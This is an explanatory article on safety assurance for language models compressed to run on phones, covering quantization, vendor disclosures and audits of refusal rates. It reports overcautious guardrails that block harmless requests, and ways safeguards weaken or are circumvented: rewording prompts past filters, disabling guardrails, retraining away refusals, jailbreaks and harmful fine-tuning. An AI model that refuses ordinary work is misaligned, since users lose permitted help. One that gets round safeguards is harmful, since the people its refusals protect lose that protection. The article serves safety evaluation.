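# Safety assurance for language models that run on phones and other edge devices

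## How language models are made to run on phones, and which safeguards stay behind

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or other device instead of on a company's servers. Engineers call phones, laptops, cars and other machines at the user's end of the network "edge devices". A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, usually several billion of them. With a cloud assistant such as ChatGPT, the weights stay in a data center, so the phone sends each message there and receives the reply. An on-device model's weights are stored on the phone itself, so the model can answer without sending the message anywhere.

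*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on compressing models for edge devices, gives four reasons to run them there: shorter delays, offline use, lower server costs and fewer transfers of sensitive data off the device. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an Android game with small models built in that works offline and sends no data off the phone. The game's developer also avoids server costs that grow with every answer. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, also says that local models protect privacy better, but it lists malware on the device among the main threats to them. The benefits of running locally arise because the model's maker does not see the conversation, which also makes the model hard to supervise.

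### Fitting the weights into memory

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB. The same model takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. A typical phone has 8 to 12 GB of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and open apps.

The model has less memory available than those totals suggest. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, found only 2.7 to 2.9 GB free on one 8 GB Android phone with other apps open. They tried to load a 2.6-billion-weight model at 4 bits. Their app estimated that the weights and the cache that holds the conversation so far would need about 2.5 GB. The app also reserves 450 MB for the system, so it did not load the model. A 1.2-billion-weight model from the same family loaded and ran at a comfortable reading speed. On such a phone, a 3-billion-weight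 model is therefore too large at 16 bits and marginal at 4. In an earlier trial by the same group, a 7-billion-weight model left an 8 GB Samsung phone beyond recovery, though this happened once and they have not reproduced it.

More expensive phones can run somewhat larger models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for 2026 flagships from Samsung, Google and Motorola at roughly 4 billion 4-bit weights. On its most capable devices, Apple gets around the limit by keeping a 20-billion-weight model in flash storage and activating only 1 to 4 billion weights at a time.

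Compression also makes models faster. The processor has to read the active weights from memory to produce each token, and Lin and colleagues show that on a single user's device this reading, not the arithmetic, limits the speed. The processor can read weights a quarter the size about four times as fast.

### Rounding eight weights by hand

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can encode only 16 different values, so every weight has to become one of 16 integers, say −8 to 7. Since the weights themselves are mostly small fractions, the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. In the version that Lin and colleagues write down, for $N$ bits,

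$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),$$

where $w$ is a weight in the original, $s$ is the group's scaling factor and $\hat{w}$ is the weight that the compressed copy uses. Take eight invented weights. The largest in size is −0.80, so the scaling factor is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Integer stored | Weight after rounding | Rounding error |
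|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.27 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| −0.06 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.68 | 6.8 | 7 | 0.70 | +0.02 |

No error here exceeds 0.05, half the scaling factor. That is still large for the small weights, since 0.04 has been rounded to zero and −0.06 has grown by two thirds. A single large weight increases the rounding error for the rest of its group. If −0.80 were −3.20, the scaling factor would be 0.40, and 0.12, 0.04 and −0.06 would all round to zero. Formats therefore use small groups, so that an outlier affects only a few weights. But each group needs its own scaling factor, which takes space. A 16-bit factor adds 2 bits per weight in groups of eight, and half a bit in groups of 32.

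Two bits can represent only four values, which Apple's technical report on its language models (Apple, 2025) sets at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the scaling factor. If the scaling factor is chosen so that the lowest value is −0.80, each of the eight weights is rounded to ±0.27 or ±0.80, and the largest error rises from 0.04 to 0.24. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding error.

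### The methods in use

The procedure in the table is round-to-nearest, the simplest form of post-training quantization. It needs no data and almost no time, and it does little damage at 8 bits but can fail badly at lower precision. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) applied round-to-nearest to OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The original scored 8.34 and the 4-bit build 10.54. The 3-bit build scored about 7,300, which means it no longer worked as a language model.

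Their own method, GPTQ, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the rounding error. This is meant to keep the layer's output close to what the original layer would produce on a set of sample passages. With GPTQ, the same model scored 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3. The sample was 128 passages of ordinary web text, which presumably contains few harmful requests and few refusals, so nothing in the procedure specifically preserves refusal. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only accuracy, and called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, especially bias.

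AWQ, a method by Lin and colleagues, is based on the finding that 1% or less of a model's weights matter far more than the rest. The size of the signals passing through the weights identifies the important ones much better than the size of the weights themselves. In a 3-bit build of a model with 6.7 billion weights, leaving the 1% chosen by signal size unrounded reduced perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4, close to the original model's 10.9. Choosing the 1% by weight size reduced it only to 22.4. Mixing precisions within a layer is awkward for the hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights before rounding and divides their inputs by the same amount. In the table above, doubling 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.10, and halving that gives 0.05. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the scaling factor stays the same because −0.80 is still the largest weight. Too large a multiplier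 would change the scaling factor and increase the rounding errors in the other weights.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers and phones. It covers a family of formats with names such as Q4_K_M, where "Q4" means 4 bits, "K" is the family and "M" is the medium variant. According to Hugging Face, the site where most open models circulate, the basic Q4_K format groups 256 weights into eight blocks of 32, each with a 6-bit scaling factor and a 6-bit minimum that shifts the block's range. Each group uses 1,024 bits for the weights, 96 for the scaling factors and minimums, and 32 for two further 16-bit numbers, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight. A Q4_K_M file averages more because it compresses only the less sensitive weights to 4 bits, as *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) describes, and keeps the rest at higher precision. For Llama 3.1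 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, 4.00 for the "3-bit" Q3_K_M and 3.16 for the "2-bit" Q2_K. At 4.89 bits per weight, the 3-billion-weight model takes about 1.8 GB, compared with 1.5 GB at exactly 4 bits.

The name is an even poorer guide to how closely a build follows its original. Before rounding, the person who makes the file can run a little ordinary text through the model to find out which weights matter most (known in llama.cpp as an "importance matrix"). Shekar and colleagues made 4-bit files of one small model with and without this step and measured how far each file's next-word predictions drifted from the original's. The step cut the drift from 0.118 to 0.036 without changing the file size, so two files with the same model name, format and size can differ threefold in drift. *Llamas on the Web* (2026)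 observes that nobody ever documented the design decisions behind the K formats, and Kurt traces them to discussions among volunteer programmers. Kurt also found that rounding hurts some abilities more than others. In the smallest 3-bit format, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 77.6% to 68.3% on school mathematics but only from 72.5% to 71.9% on a test of common sense. A good average score therefore does not show that a particular behavior has survived rounding.

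In quantization-aware training, the maker continues training the model while rounding its weights at every step. The training score then reflects the damage from rounding, and the weights adjust to reduce it. Because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, it gives training no slope to follow, so the standard trick is to treat it as a straight line when computing corrections. Apple compressed its 3-billion-weight model to 2 bits per weight this way, let training choose the scaling factors too, and then trained small sets of additional weights, known as adapters, to recover lost quality. Meta released quantized versions of its small Llama 3.2 models, some made with quantization-aware training and others with a post-training method. The practical difference for safety is who can use each method. Quantization-aware training requires the maker's data and a lot of computing, whereas anyone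 with a decent computer can run post-training quantization on open weights in minutes, and the maker may never hear of the result.

### The safeguards of a cloud service, and what is left of them

A company that runs a cloud assistant can limit misuse in several ways. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds guardrails, which are separate filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out. It can also keep logs, search them for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. Every user's requests go through the company's servers, so if someone finds a new way around the filters, the company can update them the same day and the update will apply to every later request.

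Companies that host language models online can monitor for misuse and ban accounts, but this operation has no counterpart on a phone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material), followed by a review of flagged accounts and, where warranted, the loss of access. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. According to its later figures, in the second half of 2025 it received 52,000 appeals against bans, overturned 1,700 bans, and sent 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation. These counts show the scale of the operation, but they don't measure how much harm the bans prevented, partly because a banned person can often open another account.

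The refusal behavior a model learns in training is stored in its weights, so it moves to the device with them. By then, however, quantization has changed nearly every weight, so experiments are needed to determine whether the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse.

Guardrails usually have to be smaller on a phone than on a server. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes filters on both the input and the output of Google's model for Android phones, so local filtering is possible. But a filter on a phone has to share two or three gigabytes of memory and a battery with the model it checks, while OpenAI can use a reasoning model for the same task. The filter also runs on the user's own hardware, and a determined user who extracts the model's weights can run them without the filter.

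Most logs disappear by design when a model runs on a phone. Google's service keeps no record of a request or its result once it has finished, because its privacy promise requires this. *LLM in the Middle* points out that malware, or anyone else in control of the device, can easily switch off or change a log kept on the phone, so keeping one would not help much. Account bans do not work either, because a model that runs offline needs no account. The same review notes that limits on the number of requests are also lost. Without them, a person can try thousands of phrasings to get past a refusal without anyone noticing.

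When a model runs on a phone, a change that developers could make on a server the same day has to be sent out as a software update. The update reaches a phone only when the phone downloads it, and for some models there is no way to deliver updates.

### Who controls the model

How much of this protection remains depends on how the model got onto the device, and there are three common arrangements.

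The maker of the operating system may supply a system model that many apps share. On Android, Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation describes a service, AICore, that stores the model, updates it and runs the safety checks on every app's requests. Apple lets app developers use its 3-billion-weight model in a similar way. A single company therefore chooses the build, knows exactly which build it is and can replace it. But Apple's control is incomplete because it also lets developers train adapters, which change how the model behaves in their apps.

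An app-bundled model is one that an app includes or downloads for its own use. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running models securely on phones, describes developers putting small open models such as Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma into their apps, sometimes several in one app. The developer chooses the build and decides whether to add a guardrail. *Less Is More* describes a small team's integration, which took five days and narrowed nine candidate models to two. The paper classifies failures as wrongly formatted answers, broken constraints, declining context quality, slowness and trouble settling on a model, with no category for harmful output. It concludes that the most reliable feature is the one that requires least of the model. That is probably good for safety too, since a model that only fills in a fixed form can do less damage. Developers also have weak control over the weights. *TZ-LLM*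 (2025), citing earlier research, reports that most mobile apps leave their model files unprotected, and that attackers can read the weights of the others from memory.

Users can also download open weights and run them in a general-purpose program. They choose the model, the format and the file, which often comes from someone who had no part in making the original model. llama.cpp's documentation links to a web page where anyone can make a new build without installing anything. The safeguards are whatever refusal behavior remains in the weights and any filter the user adds. A user may also retrain the model to refuse less, or pick a build that someone else has already altered. If the maker later finds a fault and withdraws the model, copies already downloaded keep working.

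### What assurance means

Assurance is a stated claim that something is safe, together with the evidence for that claim. Either part can be missing. For example, a company may call its model "responsible" without saying what evidence would show otherwise, or a researcher may publish a refusal rate that no one has used to support a safety claim about any product.

*Nexus* is a small, complete example of testing a different kind of safety claim, that a model will fit on a given device. Its program labels models as fitting or too large, and Shekar and colleagues checked those labels on emulated devices. All 17 combinations of model and device labelled as fitting loaded, and 14 of the 15 labelled as too large failed. These results support the labels but don't show whether what the models write is safe, although the paper uses the word "safe" throughout.

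A claim about what a model writes has to name the build, since two files with the same label can differ. It also has to name the filters and the app around the model, since the same weights with and without a guardrail are two different products. The hardware makes a small difference too. When Shekar and colleagues ran one file through 180 test questions on a phone and on a server, it got the same mark on 171 of them. The two processors do the same arithmetic in a different order, which can change a borderline answer. A usable claim might be that this 4-bit build, with these filters and on this version of the operating system, declines harmful requests at least as often as the 16-bit original did.

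Evidence about such claims comes from several sources. Makers publish documents about what they trained, filtered and tested. Researchers compress open models and measure what changes, test assistants already on sale, and try out repairs, on-device filters and monitoring methods that keep conversations private. Records of updates and withdrawals show what companies have done after releasing a model, and the law sets out what they must do.

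## What Apple, Google and other makers say they do

The company that supplies a system model has everything it needs to test it: the original model, the compressed build, the filters and the prompts that caused problems in earlier versions. Outside researchers usually have only a finished phone. Makers' documents could therefore be the best evidence about a build, if the makers publish what they measured.

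### Apple's 2026 models

In June 2026 Apple described the third generation of its Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence's writing, dictation and Siri features. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, which Apple keeps in flash storage. Most of them are divided into groups called experts. A small part of the model selects which experts to load based on the prompt, and updates the selection periodically as the model generates its answer. Apple sets the number of active weights for each task, and its new spoken voices use 1 billion.

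This design makes the larger model harder to test. Test prompts exercise only the experts they activate, and a refusal rate measured with 1 billion active weights may not hold with 4 billion. Apple does not say which sizes it used in its safety tests, or whether its test prompts reached all the experts.

Apple does give figures for quality. Its own graders compared answers from AFM 3 Core with those from its 2025 predecessor. They preferred the new model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%, and the remaining 31% or so were presumably ties. On questions about images, they preferred the new model more than 61% of the time, excluding ties. Dictation with Core Advanced beat the older system by 44.7% to 17.6%. Apple measured all this before the end of the beta period and said it would keep improving the models, so the figures describe slightly older versions than the ones people now use.

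Apple's account of its safety work contains no figures. Apple writes that it keeps a taxonomy of sensitive content, trains its models to respect it in many languages, and runs guardrail models built for particular languages. It also employs red teams, people who deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, and has native speakers refine their work. Apple then reports "significant progress" in how well its latest models follow its principles. This could mean fewer harmful answers or fewer refusals of harmless requests. A model can easily improve on one of these by getting worse on the other, so readers can't tell what changed without a figure for each.

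Apple promised further details, including updated evaluations, in a technical report later that summer. It had made the same promise a year earlier and kept it, updating its June announcement on July 17 to say that the report was out (Apple, 2025). As of early December, no such report on the 2026 models appears to be public. On October 25, Simon (2026) wrote in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had published no model card (a developer's description of a model, its tests and its limits) for Core Advanced. The most detailed account still available of safety work on an Apple on-device model therefore concerns the previous generation.

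### What Apple measured before and after compression

Apple's 2025 technical report gives test results for its models both at 16 bits and after compression. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On-device, original | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
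| On-device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server, original | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Compression made the on-device model eight times smaller and lowered its score by only about three points on each test. The server model, which Apple compressed less, lost almost nothing on one test and gained a point on the other. The table does not include refusal rates, which would have shown whether the on-device model still declined harmful requests at 2 bits. Apple could have measured them, since it had already built sets of safety prompts and had both versions of the model.

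Apple's compression method gives good reason to expect the model's refusals to survive. GPTQ works from a sample of ordinary web text, whereas Apple's quantization-aware training repeated the stages of the original model's training with fewer steps. Apple then trained the recovery adapters on the same mix of data. If those stages included the examples that taught the original model to refuse, the 2-bit model learned from them again with its rounding errors in place. But this conclusion is inferred from the training method rather than measured, and the model's IFEval score still fell by almost three points, even though the original training presumably covered following instructions too.

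According to the safety section of the same report, the taxonomy then had 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes. Apple built test sets on sensitive content for tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, and had people inside and outside the company grade the answers alongside automatic graders. It compared its models with those of other companies. It also tested each feature separately, because a summary of a message and a generated cartoon can go wrong in different ways. When problems turn up after release, Apple may add terms to an overrides list until a later model fixes the problems. A slur on that list might trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a custom emoji.

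Apple probably ran some of these safety tests on the compressed 2-bit build, at least when testing features. It says it assessed every feature before release, and features on a phone use the compressed model, but it doesn't confirm which version it tested. In its quality comparisons, Apple marks the rival models that graders compared with the compressed build, so it evidently kept track of the version being tested. In the safety section, it doesn't distinguish between versions or give any rates, even for the comparison with other companies' models.

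Apple may have disclosed more in the past. Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI*, an undated summary, mentions benchmarks on which Apple's on-device and server models broke safety rules less often than leading commercial and open models. Such results depend heavily on who wrote the prompts. If the prompts followed the same taxonomy that guided Apple's training, its models had an advantage because they were in effect trained for the test.

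For the 2026 models, Apple doesn't provide even a quality comparison. It says that quantization-aware training compressed them "substantially while maintaining high accuracy", but doesn't give the number of bits or a score for the originals. Simon found that the file holding Core Advanced's 20 billion weights takes up 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per weight, so this larger model is probably compressed as heavily as its 2025 predecessor.

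### The filters as seen from outside

Simon also provides the best available check on whether Apple's filters exist in the form Apple describes. Apple's license forbids reverse engineering, so Simon opened no model files and instead monitored one MacBook Pro's system log, file reads, memory use and power use.

A request passed through two separate processes. One held two small models of 300 million weights each, a safety classifier and a guard for images. The other ran Core Advanced. A text sanitizer, a list of forbidden output tokens and a configuration for checking output also appeared in the log. After a long request, the whole system used 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for the safety process. Apple uses about a third of the memory for filtering, which is some evidence that it takes the filters seriously.

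Simon inferred what these parts do from their names and did not test how well they work. The traces do support Apple's general description, in which it places separate guardrail models around the main one. They also suggest that Apple could replace the filters without changing the main model, because the two run separately and split text into tokens differently.

Outsiders can see much less of the training. Apple says it built the 2026 family "in collaboration with Google" but does not explain who did what. Simon could measure only one part of Google's contribution, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary is the same size as that of Google's Gemma 3. People outside the two companies cannot tell whether any of the refusal training came from Google.

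### What Apple asks of app developers

Apps use the on-device model through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. In Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a safety engineer explains that guardrails check everything that goes into the model, including the developer's instructions, the user's text and the model's calls to outside tools. They also check the output, in case someone has worded a request to get past the input check. If either check flags a problem, the app receives an error instead of an answer.

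The engineer tells developers that with these guardrails they "don't have to worry about the worst", but most of the advice that follows is about the remaining risks. Apple trained the model to give a developer's instructions priority over the user's prompt, so developers should write safety rules into the instructions and never put a user's text there. Wrapping the user's words in a prompt written by the developer is safer than passing them to the model alone, and letting people choose from a fixed list is safest. The engineer concedes that written instructions are not bulletproof.

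One of its examples is an app that invents bagel flavors. The model might suggest one with nuts, so the app should warn people with allergies. A filter for hateful or violent text would not catch this, because the text is harmless and the danger is that someone with an allergy eats the bagel. Only the developer knows that the app is about food, which is a good reason to give developers part of the responsibility. The same reasoning applies to any system model that many apps share.

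Apple compares the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where something harmful gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The layers give less protection if they fail for the same reasons, which they may. For example, a request in a rare dialect could get past the input filter, the model itself and the output filter because all three were trained on little text in that dialect. Apple gives no figure for how often any layer fails or how often they fail together.

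Apple also asks developers to collect prompts that cover the app's normal uses and prompts likely to cause trouble, run them all through the finished app, and use the results to spot changes when Apple updates the model. This is good advice, and for most apps it may produce the only test of the exact combination of model, filters and instructions that users encounter. Developers have to do this testing without knowing the guardrails' error rates, and the results normally stay with them.

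In Apple's contract for the Foundation Models framework, developers agree to follow its acceptable use requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them, according to a copy of the clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. The clause doesn't specify what counts as reasonable. AppleMagazine reported in 2026 that Apple had revised its terms for the framework and for access to its models, so the clause may have changed since.

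Adapters used to be the weakest point in Apple's control, since a developer who trains extra weights can also train away refusals. The license agreement that Apple (2025) issued in October allowed adapters only for purposes permitted by its acceptable use requirements, but this relied on the developer's promise and put no technical barrier in the way of a harmful adapter. Simon reports that Apple has since dropped developers' adapters from its 2026 operating systems while continuing to use its own, and guesses that the reason was that they broke with every new model. The change removes one way of weakening the model.

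According to Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page, developers can now use the framework's interface for server models, including Claude and Gemini, as well as on-device ones. An app "built with Foundation Models" may therefore send its requests to a data center, and readers can no longer tell from a safety claim about the framework which model answers those requests.

### Switching the guardrails off

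Developers can also loosen Apple's filters, and many want to because the filters reject harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum that began during the 2025 beta, a news app developer found that the guardrails rejected many mainstream political articles and any report of someone's death. Another developer, working on a camping assistant, saw more than half of all prompts fail, including questions about purifying water. In one beta version, the model would not name the capital of France or of several other real countries, though it answered when asked about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next beta fixed that fault.

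These complaints come from people who had a reason to complain, so they are weak evidence of how often the filters misfire overall. They do show how crude a filter's decision can be. One developer in the thread got a harmless request past a block by changing "the content" to "the text" in a prompt asking for a summary. A similar change might get a harmful request through.

An Apple employee replied in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that apps which summarize material such as news can use a permissive setting to turn the guardrails off. The model may still refuse because of its own training. The exception is sensible because a news app has to be able to summarize a report of a murder, but it means that two apps on the same phone, using the same build, can have different protection. Firebase's *SystemLanguageModel*, which describes Apple's model for developers who use Google's tools, lists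 the guardrails as an option that the developer sets when starting the model, with Apple's standard filters as the default. A user has no obvious way to see which setting an app has chosen.

The permissive setting has no effect on guided generation, in which the model fills in a form defined by the developer, because Apple keeps the default filters on there. In August 2026 the developer of a snooker app reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the default filters had blocked the question "Tell me about Judd Trump", the name of a professional player. The permissive setting solved the problem for plain text only. The developer wanted the form, which is the more controlled way to use a model, but could get an answer only by going back to free text with the guardrails off. In a case like this, over-refusal makes an app less safe as well as less useful.

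The same Apple employee said that the phone's language and region settings affect the guardrails. An outside test of the filters on a phone set to American English may therefore be weak evidence of how they behave on a phone set to Mexican Spanish. Any claim about Apple's filters has to specify the build, the region and the developer's setting.

### How Apple hears about failures

Apple says it monitors and improves its features using feedback that people submit. Users can mark a generated image with a thumbs up or down, and developers can file reports through Feedback Assistant. In the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, Apple's Ziqiao Chen explains that a guardrail block appears to developers as error code 2, and asks them to file a report with the prompt attached if the text was harmless.

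This route will bring in far more reports of over-refusal than of harmful answers. When a request is wrongly blocked, the developer sees an error message and gets annoyed. When a harmful answer gets through, no error appears, and the person who asked for it doesn't want to report it. Anyone the answer later hurts may not know that it came from a phone. Apple can still find such failures through its own red teams, but a count of reports would greatly understate them.

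Apple's usage terms for Apple Intelligence also allow the company to investigate violations and to restrict or end a person's access. But when the phone answers a request by itself, Apple would normally have nothing to investigate unless someone sent it the conversation.

### The path of a request on Android

Google similarly puts its filters in AICore, which runs Gemini Nano for Android apps. When an app sends a request, AICore checks the input, runs the model with an adapter suited to the task (such as summarizing), and checks the output before the app receives it. AICore then discards both the input and the output.

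The refusal rate of Gemini Nano without an adapter is not enough to determine how the summarizing feature, which uses one, responds to the same text. The same is true of Apple's features, which also run on adapters. Apple says it includes safety examples when training its adapters.

Without records, Google cannot count its filters' mistakes. A cloud company that publishes no test results before a launch can still search its logs afterward, but Apple and Google cannot do that for conversations that stay on the phone. Tests before release are therefore the main chance to measure an on-device model's failure rate, so withholding the results is a more serious omission than it would be for a cloud model.

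Makers might hold back because published test prompts would help attackers and soon end up in other models' training data. They could avoid both problems by keeping the prompts private and publishing only two rates, one for the original model and one for the compressed build. Readers would have to trust the company's figures, as they already do for the 45.6% and the MMLU scores, but they could see whether compression had made a difference. They could also hold the company accountable for its figures if an outside test later produced different results.

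## Audits of refusal in compressed models

Apple and Google publish no refusal rates for their compressed models, but outside researchers can measure these rates for open-weight models. They compress the model, send the same harmful requests to the compressed and original versions, and compare how often each refuses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies. Audits disagree most at this precision.

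### Early audits

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) was an early audit. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a later paper on how well compressed models recognize danger, summarizes it as finding that compression could make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit builds sometimes held up better than coarser ones. Also in 2024, Belkhiter and colleagues found that compression made a model more resistant to complex jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal.

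Multiple-choice safety tests can miss the loss of a model's ability to refuse. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, reviewed six earlier studies and found that three had used only multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, not whether it declines a request. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the same as the normal model. But human reviewers judged only 59% of its written answers to harmful questions safe, compared with 91% for the normal model.

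Kharinaev and colleagues therefore wrote a set of 1,067 open questions that a safe model should mostly deflect. Five linguists rated answers from four versions of Llama, and a language model, Gemma 2 27B, rated the rest after its ratings matched the linguists' 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers Gemma rated safe. QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM are post-training methods, like AWQ.

| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
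|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. A later version of the study covers 66 builds, and Kaya reports that it again finds no method that is consistently the safest. A developer therefore can't ensure that a compressed model stays safe just by choosing a well-regarded method.

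In the linguists' ratings, compressing Llama to 2 bits with QuIP# raised its share of unsafe answers from 7.4% to 13.5%, and another 6.3% of its answers were gibberish or repeated text. Part of the drop in safety at very low precision therefore occurs because the model can no longer answer at all.

### When compression includes more training

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger losses. The researchers measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, and concluded that every compression method they tried made models less safe. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 0.3% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 42.4% when compressed to 4 bits with AWQ.

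Those two figures come from different tests. Chen and colleagues scored the AWQ builds with altered sampling settings, which make a model's choice of words more random, and the original model already answered 29.8% under those settings. With the same settings for both, the rise is about 13 points instead of 42. For Gemma 7B, attack success rose from 9.4% to 17.9%.

The other three methods in the study train the model further on a few examples while compressing it. With ten ordinary conversations as the examples, attack success for the 4-bit Llama builds was 18.5% under AQLM, 16.9% under LLM-QAT and 42.3% under QLoRA. Rounding is probably not the main cause of the weakened refusals, since the 8-bit builds round sixteen times more finely and did almost as badly, at 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%. The extra training is a likelier cause, because earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that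 even slight further training can weaken refusals in an uncompressed model. When the ten examples were harmful or encouraged blind obedience, attack success for the 4-bit Llama builds rose to between 71% and 85%.

This matters for system models because Apple uses quantization-aware training, and LLM-QAT is a form of it. Such training evidently does not protect refusals by itself, although Apple repeated the stages of its original training rather than using ten conversations.

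### Kadadekar's 51 combinations

People who compress models usually check quality first. If a compressed model still writes good summaries and correct code, they may test its safety only lightly or not at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether good quality results justify this limited safety testing.

The audit covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights: two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, plus Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Kadadekar tested them in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to the nominally 2-bit Q2_K, and added five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Six of the resulting 51 combinations of model and format serve as baselines, using the 16-bit original for each of the four smaller models and an 8-bit build for each of the two largest.

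Each combination received up to 735 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and writing code, and 468 safety prompts. Of the safety prompts, 220 were harmful requests or jailbreaks, and the others tested truthfulness and bias. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar then looked for builds whose quality had risen or had fallen by no more than 2 points, while refusals had fallen by at least 10 points. Nine builds met both conditions.

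| Build | Change in quality | Change in refusals, by keywords | Change in refusals, by judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
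| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

This table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other four are Qwen builds that also refused less often, but a quality check would have caught at least the two smaller ones, whose BERTScore fell by 13 to 14 points. Mistral 7B in Q2_K would have been the tenth build in the table, but it missed the quality condition by 0.1 points.

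### Keywords and judges

The last column of the table comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the same experiments in more detail. Banterhearts is Kadadekar's project, as its website confirms, so the report explains the paper's numbers but does not independently replicate them.

Kadadekar counted refusals with a program that searches each answer for about 15 standard phrases, and with a language model, Gemma 3 12B, that labeled each answer. The keyword search misses hedged refusals and some contractions, such as "I can't". The two methods often give very different results. For the 8-bit baseline of Mistral 7B, the keyword search found refusals to 23.6% of harmful prompts, and the judge model found refusals to 91.3%. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, reports that the methods' agreement on direct harmful requests had a kappa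 of 0.013, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The falls in refusal rate that the paper headlines, of 12 to 68 points, are based on keyword counts. Its other well-known result, that no build in the popular Q4_K_M format moved by more than 3 points, is based on the judge's labels. By keyword count, the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 76.4% to 66.4%, although the judge labeled every answer a refusal before and after compression. The gap between formats is still wide when both are compared on the judge's labels, with a largest change of 2.7 points among the Q4_K_M builds and 56.8 among the AWQ builds. The 56.8-point change was presumably in one of the two largest models, whose judged AWQ rates the technical report does not list.

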